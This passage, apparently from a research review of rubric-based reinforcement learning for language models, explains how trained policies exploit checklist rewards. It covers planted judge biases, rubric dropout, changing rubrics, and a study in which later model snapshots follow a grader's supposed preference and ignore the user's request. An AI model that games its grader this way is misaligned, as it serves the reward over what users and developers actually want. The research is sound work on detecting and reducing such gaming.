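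The imbalance arises because the contents of a good answer are easier to list than the ways an answer can go wrong. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a rubric from the same medical collection that shows the result. The question asks at what age children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One sentence would be enough, since the injury is most common between the ages of one and four. Two of the rubric's 16 items call for a brief answer that keeps to the age range. Others require a section headed "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and two synonyms for the injury, each used at least twice. A model that answered the question as a parent probably intended would fail most of the 16 items.

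More absence items would help only if they covered the right failures. On the landlord's original list, two absence items, the word limit and the ban on "late fee", together carry half of the weight, and reply B still passes.

### Missing items or faulty arithmetic

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the same reversal with a different policy and attributes much of it to adding up the items. After medical training, Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench's case-specific items rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, which the researchers had kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which requires that the referral to a doctor not be buried in text.

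The researchers could detect the incentive before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without discussing it added 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower it at all. An answer that dropped its main recommendation and mentioned one more medical term would therefore score much higher than the original.

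Grouping the items without changing their wording, and giving credit only when an answer met a whole group, recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none. The full method also gives each group a failure clause, such as one that cancels the credit if an answer delays urgent care. It raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. Missing items and adding up credit item by item both seem to contribute to the loss, since a failure clause supplies a prohibition that no item contained.

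The reversal did not appear in every domain. Two judges working without a rubric preferred the trained policy almost every time in creative writing and more often than not in dialogue. In science, the judges disagreed completely. A reminder to tenants is more like creative writing or dialogue than a medical consultation, so the medical results may overstate the danger for instructions like the landlord's.

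### A signal for when to stop

Checking every item with three strong models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that needs only the policy. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, had it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts, and measured how probable the policy found those answers with and without the rubric in view. The difference is the self-internalization gap:

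gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

A token is a word or part of a word. If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. As the gap moves towards zero, the policy becomes more likely to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

In all four runs, the gap rose and fell with the panel's reward (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of that reward's peak. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so with the weak judges it gave no reason to stop. The practical gain from using the gap is small, though. Across the three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's peak would have left the panel's reward at most 0.13 percentage points below its best, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the training judge's peak.

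The policy met far more of the rubric's items when it could see them. Before any training, its medical answers earned a panel reward of 0.75 with the rubric in view and 0.25 without it. Training with the weak judge never raised the reward without the rubric above 0.38. Evidently, the policy could already meet most of the requirements before training, but could not identify them without seeing the rubric.

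The gap cannot reveal the second kind of failure, because it measures how close the policy has come to the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept improving almost to the end, yet judges without the rubric preferred the original policy.

### How much weight the study can bear

The four main runs used a small policy, and each configuration was trained only once. Larger policies were used only in medicine with the weak judge, so the 85.8% and 78.4% figures come from a single run of a 7-billion-parameter model.

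The rubrics were also machine-written. When the researchers repeated the comparison with HealthBench's human-written items, the reversal was milder. On 33% of the prompts where both kinds of judging produced a clear winner, the rubric favoured the trained policy while the judges without a rubric favoured the original, compared with 70% for the machine-written items. The overall rating fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. Presence items carry 76.1% of the weight in HealthBench, which fits the researchers' explanation but doesn't prove it.

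Every judge marked all of an answer's items in one call, which can make verdicts less accurate. This probably matters little here, because judging items separately changed the models' agreement with experts by less than 1.5 points on a set of expert-marked medical answers.

In the same test, the panel's members were only about as accurate as the strong training judge, which is a more serious reason to doubt the panel. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the experts' verdicts, the panel's members scored between 79 and 81, and the judge scored 80. So when the panel and the judge disagree, the judge isn't necessarily wrong, and some of the 15% to 21% of new credits the panel rejected in medicine may have been deserved. The contrast between the two judges is better supported, because the weak judge scored lower, with 76 in medicine and 75 in science.

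Judges without a rubric also have biases, and this study's prompt encouraged some of them. It told the judges to pay special attention to factual correctness, count false claims, and prefer a short accurate answer to a long list with several errors. An answer with 3 errors in 40 claims would get a lower accuracy mark than one with 1 error in 10, even though a smaller share of its claims is wrong. The trained policy's answers contained more claims and more errors, but the share of claims that were wrong was almost unrelated to how many presence items an answer met. Some of the fall in factual correctness may therefore reflect length.

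With the strong judge, the policy's HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 31.6%. With the weak judge, it peaked at 29.3% and then lost about a fifth of the gain (the paper reports a quarter). These gains are limited evidence for the training, because HealthBench also mostly rewards answers for what they include. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that a policy can improve on HealthBench's case-specific items while getting much worse on criteria that physicians agreed on. Nobody asked patients, or doctors reading the answers afresh, which policy they preferred.

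### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, researchers can't observe an answer's true quality or separate one bias of the judge from another. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore plant a known bias. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus to an ordinary judge's score:

reward = ordinary score + 0.5 × bonus

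The bonus is 1 if a second judge detects the chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a rigid format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two sets of prompts, one for following instructions and one for health questions.

The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings. The two exceptions were blessings in the instruction data and the rigid format in the health data, perhaps because the policy rarely produced those features by chance. The table shows when exploitation began in the other six. The odds ratio, measured over the first 60 steps, compares how often the feature appeared in good answers and in poor ones. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers.

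| Data | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Rigid format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each set of prompts, the policy found a bias sooner when the favored feature already tended to appear in good answers, and training reinforced the two together. Something similar could happen with the landlord's reminder. Kind messages often open with good wishes, so a judge that slightly favors them would probably make them more common quickly, and the answers would look sensible at first. There were only six cases, but the pattern held when the researchers made the bonus larger or smaller.

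The damage depended on which bias was planted. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, the policy scored 33.3 after training without a planted bias and 23.7 after training with the bias towards self-praise. The corresponding HealthBench scores were 47.4 and 36.1, while the bias towards particular words lowered the score only to 44.4. Real biases are unlikely to be as large or as clear-cut as a bonus of 0.5, so the experiment shows how reward hacking can develop but not how common it is.

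Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that searches training logs for the start of exploitation. It had access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the planted bias. The better version of the agent detected all six cases and located the start to within 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three of the six, because a blessing in an answer looks harmless unless you compare late answers with early ones.

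### Why mistakes about the best answers matter most

A judge's mistakes do more harm at some levels of quality than at others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, start from a standard result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original policy:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

β is the strength of the penalty, so a small β means heavy training. Because the reward is in the exponent, the trained policy concentrates on the answers with the highest scores. If u is an answer's rank by the judge's score among the original policy's answers, from 0 to 1, and q(u) is its rank by true quality, the average quality after training is:

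average quality = ∫ q(u) × exp(u ÷ β) du ÷ [β × (exp(1 ÷ β) − 1)]

The integral runs from 0 to 1. A mistake at a high u counts much more than the same mistake at a low u, and the difference grows as β shrinks. The table applies the formula to three judges. A value of 95 means an average answer after training is better than 95% of the original policy's answers.

| Judge | Light training (β = 1) | Heavy training (β = 0.05) |
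|---|---|---|
| Ranks every answer correctly | 58 | 95 |
| Reverses the order of the best 40% | 57 | 65 |
| Reverses the order of the worst 40% | 57 | 95 |

After light training, the three judges are almost indistinguishable. After heavy training, judging mistakes about good answers cause a 30-point drop, while mistakes about poor answers have no visible effect. This would explain why a rubric can work well early in training and fail later. It also suggests that the landlord's list would be safe as long as most of the policy's messages left out Friday. Once most messages pass every item, the list can't be used to tell a kind message from a threat.

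The theory assumes that the judge's score depends only on an answer's quality. Real judges give equally good answers different scores because of features such as length, and a policy can exploit that as well.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 refine rubrics by comparing two strong answers and adding items that distinguish them. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with these rubrics. On medical prompts, the policy won 21.7% of comparisons with a stronger version of the model when the rubrics came from the prompt alone. The win rate rose to 22.4% when the rubrics were refined with one pair of good answers, 26.5% with one pair of great answers, and 34.4% with four varied pairs of great answers. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged these comparisons, so some of the gain may reflect its biases. But the policy's HealthBench score also rose, from 0.300 to 0.351.

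### Policies that aim at the grader

Training can reinforce habits that exploit a judge even if the policy doesn't know the judge exists. Højmark and colleagues study something more deliberate. They use "reward-seeking" to mean how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. In their experiment with the broken promise, the late snapshot of o3 depended far more on this belief than the early one did.

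They found a similar trend in ordinary coding. They used invented documents to teach copies of each snapshot that the grader preferred one style, such as a particular kind of quotation mark, while users or developers preferred another. On average across 14 coding tests, later snapshots followed the grader's preference more. When the documents described conflicting preferences between two other parties, such as users and developers, behaviour changed comparatively little from earlier to later snapshots. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a striking example, a user asks for an odd number, but the model finds data indicating that a grader rewards even numbers and disregards the user's request.

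Training to cheat strengthened the tendency to follow the grader's supposed preference. When the researchers tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests, its behaviour shifted towards that preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

These experiments did not involve training on checklists, but they point to a problem that better checklists may not solve. A policy that aims for reward and one that aims for what the landlord meant would write the same reminder whenever the checklist is right, so training would reward them equally. They would differ when the checklist is wrong or when they predict that nobody is grading.

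### Leaving out items at random

Yang and colleagues propose a low-overhead countermeasure called rubric dropout. At each training step, the system ignores a randomly chosen share of the rubric's items, often 30% or 50%, but always keeps at least three. All the answers to a prompt are graded on the same items, so GRPO can still compare them. A trick that satisfies one item then raises the score only some of the time, while an answer that is better in many ways scores well whichever items remain.

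The researchers trained Qwen3 policies of three sizes on RubricHub's medical and scientific rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to separate test questions. In the medical run with the largest policy and no dropout, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The table shows the stronger judge's scores with no dropout and with 50% dropout. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

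| Policy and field | Peak, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Peak, dropout | Late, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 69.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 28.8 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 63.4 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 19.8 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 52.3 | 37.8 |

Dropout improved the late scores in five of the six cases, by up to 7 points, but hardly changed the peaks. It slows the decline without preventing it. In science, the 8B policy's peak without dropout was 10 points above its later average with dropout, so stopping at the right time helped more than dropout did. But a developer who can't afford a stronger judge may not know when to stop, and dropout needs no extra calls to a judge. The best dropout rate varied with the policy and the field. In the one series of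 medical runs that tested rates as high as 60%, the policy scored slightly worse at 60% than with no dropout.

Near-duplicate items weaken the method. If two items both reward a greeting and each has a 50% chance of being left out, both are absent only a quarter of the time. Block dropout groups similar items and drops them together, so both are absent half the time. It improved the stronger judge's scores late in training by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

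Dropout can't add an item that nobody wrote, so Reply B passes every selection from the landlord's original list. If the list also includes "Does not hint at penalties", 50% dropout removes that item in about half of the training steps, and in those steps the threat can again earn full marks. Yang and colleagues suggest exempting items that must always apply from dropout, but they did not test this. Other methods change the rubric itself. *RubricArmor* repairs defects before training, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises items in response to the policy's mistakes.

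## Changing the checklist while training is under way

Some methods revise the checklist during training, using answers that its writers had not seen. New items can close loopholes like the one reply B exploits. But whoever writes them has to interpret the instruction again, often after seeing the policy's recent answers.

### Why a fixed checklist goes stale

People who write a checklist can forbid only the failures they think of, and training produces others. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. One item awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky, and an answer that adds an irrelevant remark about acids gets the same 9 points. An answer that adds "This reaction is specific to CO2" earns nothing extra, which the researchers consider a missed opportunity.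 But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a new item rewarding that remark would reward a mistake.

Items also lose their effect once the policy has learned to meet them. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, point out that GRPO only compares answers to the same prompt, so an item that all of them pass has no effect on training. Once every reminder names Friday, the most heavily weighted item on the landlord's list no longer changes the policy. Their method replaces such items with harder ones while training a model to answer questions about recordings. Each question has a known correct answer, which earns a separate reward, so a bad new item can't completely change what is rewarded. The landlord's list lacks this safeguard because a reminder to tenants has no known correct answer.

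### New items from pairs of answers

Rezaei and colleagues start with a fixed rubric and add to it at every training step:

1. The current policy answers the prompt, and so does a comparison policy, which is either the model before training or the policy from the previous step.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini looks at eight pairs of answers, one from each policy, along with the existing items. It turns differences that the items don't cover into new items with positive weights. Its prompt warns of answers that follow "the letter of the law but not the spirit", and tells it to base every item on one of the two answers.
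3. A second prompt merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new items.
4. GPT-4.1-mini grades the answers on the old and new items together, and GRPO updates the policy.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on general prompts and on expert scientific prompts. The first two columns of results show scores on human-written items for unseen prompts.

| Items used in training | General prompts | Expert prompts | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length |
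|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 55.4 | 33.6 | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Human-written, fixed | 61.0 | 39.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| Human-written plus new, compared with the starting model | 62.7 | 41.4 | 54.0 | 31.5 |
| Human-written plus new, compared with the previous step | 63.2 | 41.5 | 55.0 | 30.4 |

Training with the new items raised scores on human-written items by about 2 points, so the new items don't seem to have moved the policy away from what the human authors wanted. GPT-4.1-mini graded both the training and this test, but the policies trained with new items also did better when Gemini 2.5 Pro compared whole answers. Most of the large gain on AlpacaEval disappears after the correction for length.

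The human-written items keep the target stable, because o3-mini can add to them but can't delete them. Without them, the reward would depend entirely on which differences o3-mini marks as important. The choice of comparison policy also matters, because if a habit develops slowly, the policy from the previous step will already have it, and comparing the current policy with that one may not reveal it. A comparison with the original model is more likely to.

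Rezaei and colleagues justify adding items with a bound on how far a training update can be from the ideal one:

error in the update ≤ G × total weight of the missing items

G depends on the policy, not on the rubric. Each missing item that o3-mini finds lowers the bound, assuming the item belongs on the ideal list. An item that doesn't belong there adds an error that the bound doesn't include.

One of the paper's examples shows how this can happen. A user has glyoxal, a simple organic chemical, in the lab and wants to use it to make another compound. A human-written item worth 5 points requires the answer to include glyoxal as the starting material. One of the new items, worth 4 points, requires glyoxal "unless a significant economic or safety advantage" justifies something else. An answer that makes a good case for a different chemical now fails the first item and passes the second, although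 the user asked for a way to use the glyoxal.

### Repairing the landlord's checklist and breaking it again

Suppose the original model writes reply A, the kind message, and the current policy writes reply B, the veiled threat. A model comparing them could easily notice the threat and add the fifth item from the earlier example, "Does not hint at penalties". The checklist would then match the intended reading, and A would score higher than B.

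Another possible reading of the same comparison is that B is better because it is firmer. A model that favors practical detail might then add the item "Makes clear that late payment has consequences", with a weight of 60.

| Checklist | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Original four items | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| With "Does not hint at penalties" | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| With "Makes clear that late payment has consequences" as well | 0.71 | 0.81 |

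With the second addition, B scores higher again. That addition comes from the policy's own habit, not from anything the landlord wrote. The repair is still on the list, but the two items contradict each other, so which reading the policy learns depends on their weights.

### Items based on web searches

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) train a model to search for sources and write long reports with citations. Before training, their system searches the web for each question and gives the results to GPT-4.1, which writes a set of checklist items that stay in use throughout training.

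At each training step, GPT-4.1 also receives the policy's latest answers and the sources the policy found. It writes positive items for strengths or relevant facts that the list doesn't cover, and negative items for bad habits, such as copying passages word for word to make citations look accurate. The system then deletes the changing items on which all the answers score the same. It keeps a limited number of the rest, choosing those whose scores vary most.

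After 2,500 training steps, the average score on three benchmarks was up to 2 points higher with changing items than with only the initial ones, and the gap was still growing. The gain doesn't seem to depend on a stronger outside model. In a shorter run, Qwen3-8B, the policy's starting model, wrote the items and judged the answers. The average across four benchmarks still rose by 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 when GPT models did both.

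The retrieved sources tie the items to facts the generator might not know. In a test with only fixed items, training on items written after a search gave an average score of 56.7, compared with 55.6 for items written without one. On health questions, training on items written without a search lowered the score from 37.5 to 34.8, while training on items written after one raised it slightly.

Facts can't settle what an instruction's author wanted, though. A search for rent reminders would probably find templates that mention late fees, and a generator might then treat them as part of a good reminder.

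Keeping the items whose scores vary most doesn't protect the intended reading either. If half of the reminders hint at penalties and half apologise for the bother, the scores for an item against threats and an item requiring an apology vary equally. If the policy stops making threats for a while, every answer passes the item against them, so the system deletes it. GPT-4.1 then has to detect threats again if they return. Putting the item on the permanent list would prevent its deletion.

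### Training the generator and the judge on preferences

Rubric-ARM, the system that miscounted the letter p in an earlier example, changes the judge as well as the rubric items during training. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train the rubric generator and the judge on pairs of answers labeled to show which is better. The generator writes a rubric from the instruction alone. The judge is given the instruction, the rubric and both answers, and picks one.

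The two models first learn from examples of rubrics and judgments, then take turns training. While the generator stays fixed, the judge earns a reward for choosing the answer labeled as better. Then the judge stays fixed, and the generator earns a reward when its rubric leads the judge to that answer. Reversing the order lowered average accuracy from 74.8% to 72.4%, probably because an untrained judge gives the generator a noisier signal.

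Rubric-ARM can teach a better reading of an instruction. In one example, a user asks whether a thumb war is violent. A long answer about real war distracted two other judges, and one chose it. The first item on Rubric-ARM's checklist required the answer to address thumb wars, so its judge chose the right answer.

The trained generator and judge then provide the preferences for training a policy with DPO. This raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average IFEval score from 77.3 to 80.4, compared with 78.6 for the checklist method RLCF. On InfoBench, the policy scored 83.7. RLCF's published score is 84.1, but it scored 81.5 when Xu and colleagues reran it.

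The preference labels keep the training target fixed. If the generator and the judge were rewarded only for agreeing with each other, they could settle on any convention, such as always choosing the longer answer. The labels prevent this only as far as they reflect what people want, and some of the data comes from UltraFeedback, a collection of preferences from AI models.

The judge can also learn to pick the preferred answer without applying the items properly. To discourage this, Xu and colleagues give it an extra reward for addressing every item in its explanation. Without that reward, average accuracy fell to 72.6%. But a judge that addresses every item can still reinterpret "kind" if a different meaning fits the labels better.

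### Generators that learn from their own output

*GenRubric* and *EvoLM* do without preference labels from outside. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GenRubric*, have a generator write eight rubrics for the same question. A fixed model writes one answer to fit each rubric, then grades every answer on every rubric. The main reward for a rubric is the average score of the answer written for it:

reward for rubric i = average over all rubrics j of (score of answer i on rubric j ÷ maximum score on rubric j)

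A narrow rubric should do badly, because an answer written to satisfy it will fail many of the other rubrics' items. Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing how generated and expert-written rubrics ranked eight models' answers to 700 questions. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the rank correlation rose from 0.324 to 0.452. They didn't test whether these rubrics train a better policy.

The fixed model prevents the answers and verdicts from changing to suit the generator. The generator's earlier training on about 207,000 example rubrics also helps keep it from drifting. The method spreads a good idea from one rubric if the others don't conflict with it. For instance, an answer written to avoid threats can also pass the seven rubrics that don't mention them. But if seven rubrics call for a formal letter and one for a short text message, the method favors the letter, even if the landlord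 wanted a text message. If none of the eight mentions threats, the reward can't reveal the omission.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLM*, train the generator and the policy together. One model, Qwen3-8B, does both jobs and alternates between them every 50 steps. The judge, Qwen3-1.7B, never changes. To train the generator, the system pairs a recent answer from the policy with one from 20 to 100 steps earlier, and assumes that the recent one is better. (The paper also describes two other ways of making pairs.) The generator's reward is:

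reward = 0.7 × (judge's score for the better answer − its score for the worse one) + 0.3 if the rubric has a valid format

The items became much more concrete. The share that stated a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. In one mathematics rubric, 80% of the weight was on a single item that gave the answer as 144. Stating the value makes it easy for a small judge to check an answer, but the generator supplies that value, so if it is wrong, the judge will reward the wrong answer.

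EvoLM's policy averaged 69.3% on 12 benchmarks, compared with 66.7% for a policy trained on GPT-4.1's items and 67.5% for one trained on items from an untrained Qwen3-8B. The largest gain was in writing code. On AlpacaEval, the benchmark most like ordinary requests, EvoLM's policy scored 42.2%, lower than the 45.9% for the policy trained on the untrained model's items.

Freezing the judge forces the generator to write items that the judge can already interpret. If the judge were trained alongside the generator, the two could learn to identify recent answers by a trivial feature such as formatting. But freezing the judge doesn't guarantee that the items are right. That depends on recent answers being better, which is a reasonable assumption for mathematics while the policy is improving.

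The assumption could do serious harm in the landlord's case. Suppose earlier reminders were friendly and recent ones threaten the tenants. A rubric whose only item is "Makes clear that late payment has consequences" gives the recent reminder 1 and the earlier one 0, so the generator earns 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. A rubric whose only item is "Does not hint at penalties" reverses the scores, so the generator earns −0.7 + 0.3 = −0.4 and would learn to avoid the item that restores the intended reading.

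### Removing the human-written items

Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, tested what happens when a changing rubric has no outside standard. They trained a policy based on Qwen3-4B together with a rubric generator, using medical questions from HealthBench. In the full version, the generator was rewarded for items that resembled HealthBench's human-written ones and for items that helped the policy score higher on those human-written items. In the other version, the generator never saw the human-written items, and its own rubric was used to judge whether an item helped the policy. Both versions also rewarded rubrics that were varied and distinguished between the policy's answers.

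| Training | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.5 | 56.0 | 47.8 |
| After fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning | 23.8 | 45.7 | 38.8 |
| Fixed human-written items | 27.8 | 42.2 | 32.5 |
| Changing items with the human-written standard | 36.6 | 60.5 | 53.9 |
| Changing items without it | 34.0 | 41.7 | 34.5 |

Without the standard, the policy still improved greatly on HealthBench but got worse at other medical questions and at following instructions. Fine-tuning had already lowered both scores, and training on fixed human-written items lowered them further, so the missing standard doesn't fully explain the decline. Each result comes from a single run.

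The generator's own results show more directly how the items changed. Ding and colleagues used its rubrics to choose between answers in RubricBench. Without the human-written standard, accuracy on safety pairs rose from 28.8% to 53.8%, while accuracy on instruction-following pairs fell from 54.0% to 45.2%. With the standard, instruction-following accuracy rose to 59.7%. The researchers think the items drifted towards the safety concerns prominent in medical questions. A generator with that bias might add an unnecessary warning to a rent reminder.

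### Measuring whether an item has changed its meaning

Shan and Shao propose a measure of drift, still untested, in which the judge scores the same saved answers at different points in training:

drift of an item at step t = 1 − correlation between its scores at step t and its scores at the start

Suppose that at the start of training the judge scores four saved reminders 20, 50, 70 and 90 for kindness. If it later ranks them in the opposite order, the rank correlation is −1 and the drift is 2. If it instead gives them 30, 60, 80 and 100, the drift is 0, although the judge has become more lenient. Shan and Shao suggest that when drift passes a threshold, developers should rewrite the item or have a person check it.

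If the judge is frozen and the item's wording is unchanged, the measure stays near zero however far the policy has learned to exploit the item. The judge grades the same saved answers against the same wording, so its scores change only through random variation. The policy may have learned to pass the item on greetings and "please" by writing "Hello all. Please remember that late payment will have consequences". The saved answers don't include that message, and adding it wouldn't help, because the judge would have passed it at the start too.

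The measure therefore detects only changes in the judge. It could be useful for a system like Rubric-ARM, whose judge keeps learning, but it can't show whether the judge's first reading was right. Shan and Shao also suggest comparing the scores with ratings from humans or a strong fixed judge. That could expose a bad first reading, but developers would also need ratings of the policy's latest answers to catch new ways of exploiting the judge.

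When a method rewrites an item, developers could use the same calculation to compare the old and new wording. But a large change isn't necessarily bad. Replacing "Does not contain the words 'late fee'" with "Does not hint at penalties" changes the verdict on every veiled threat, which is the purpose of the revision. To tell whether a revision fixes the item or introduces a new misreading, someone has to look at the answers whose verdicts changed and decide which ones the landlord would have sent.
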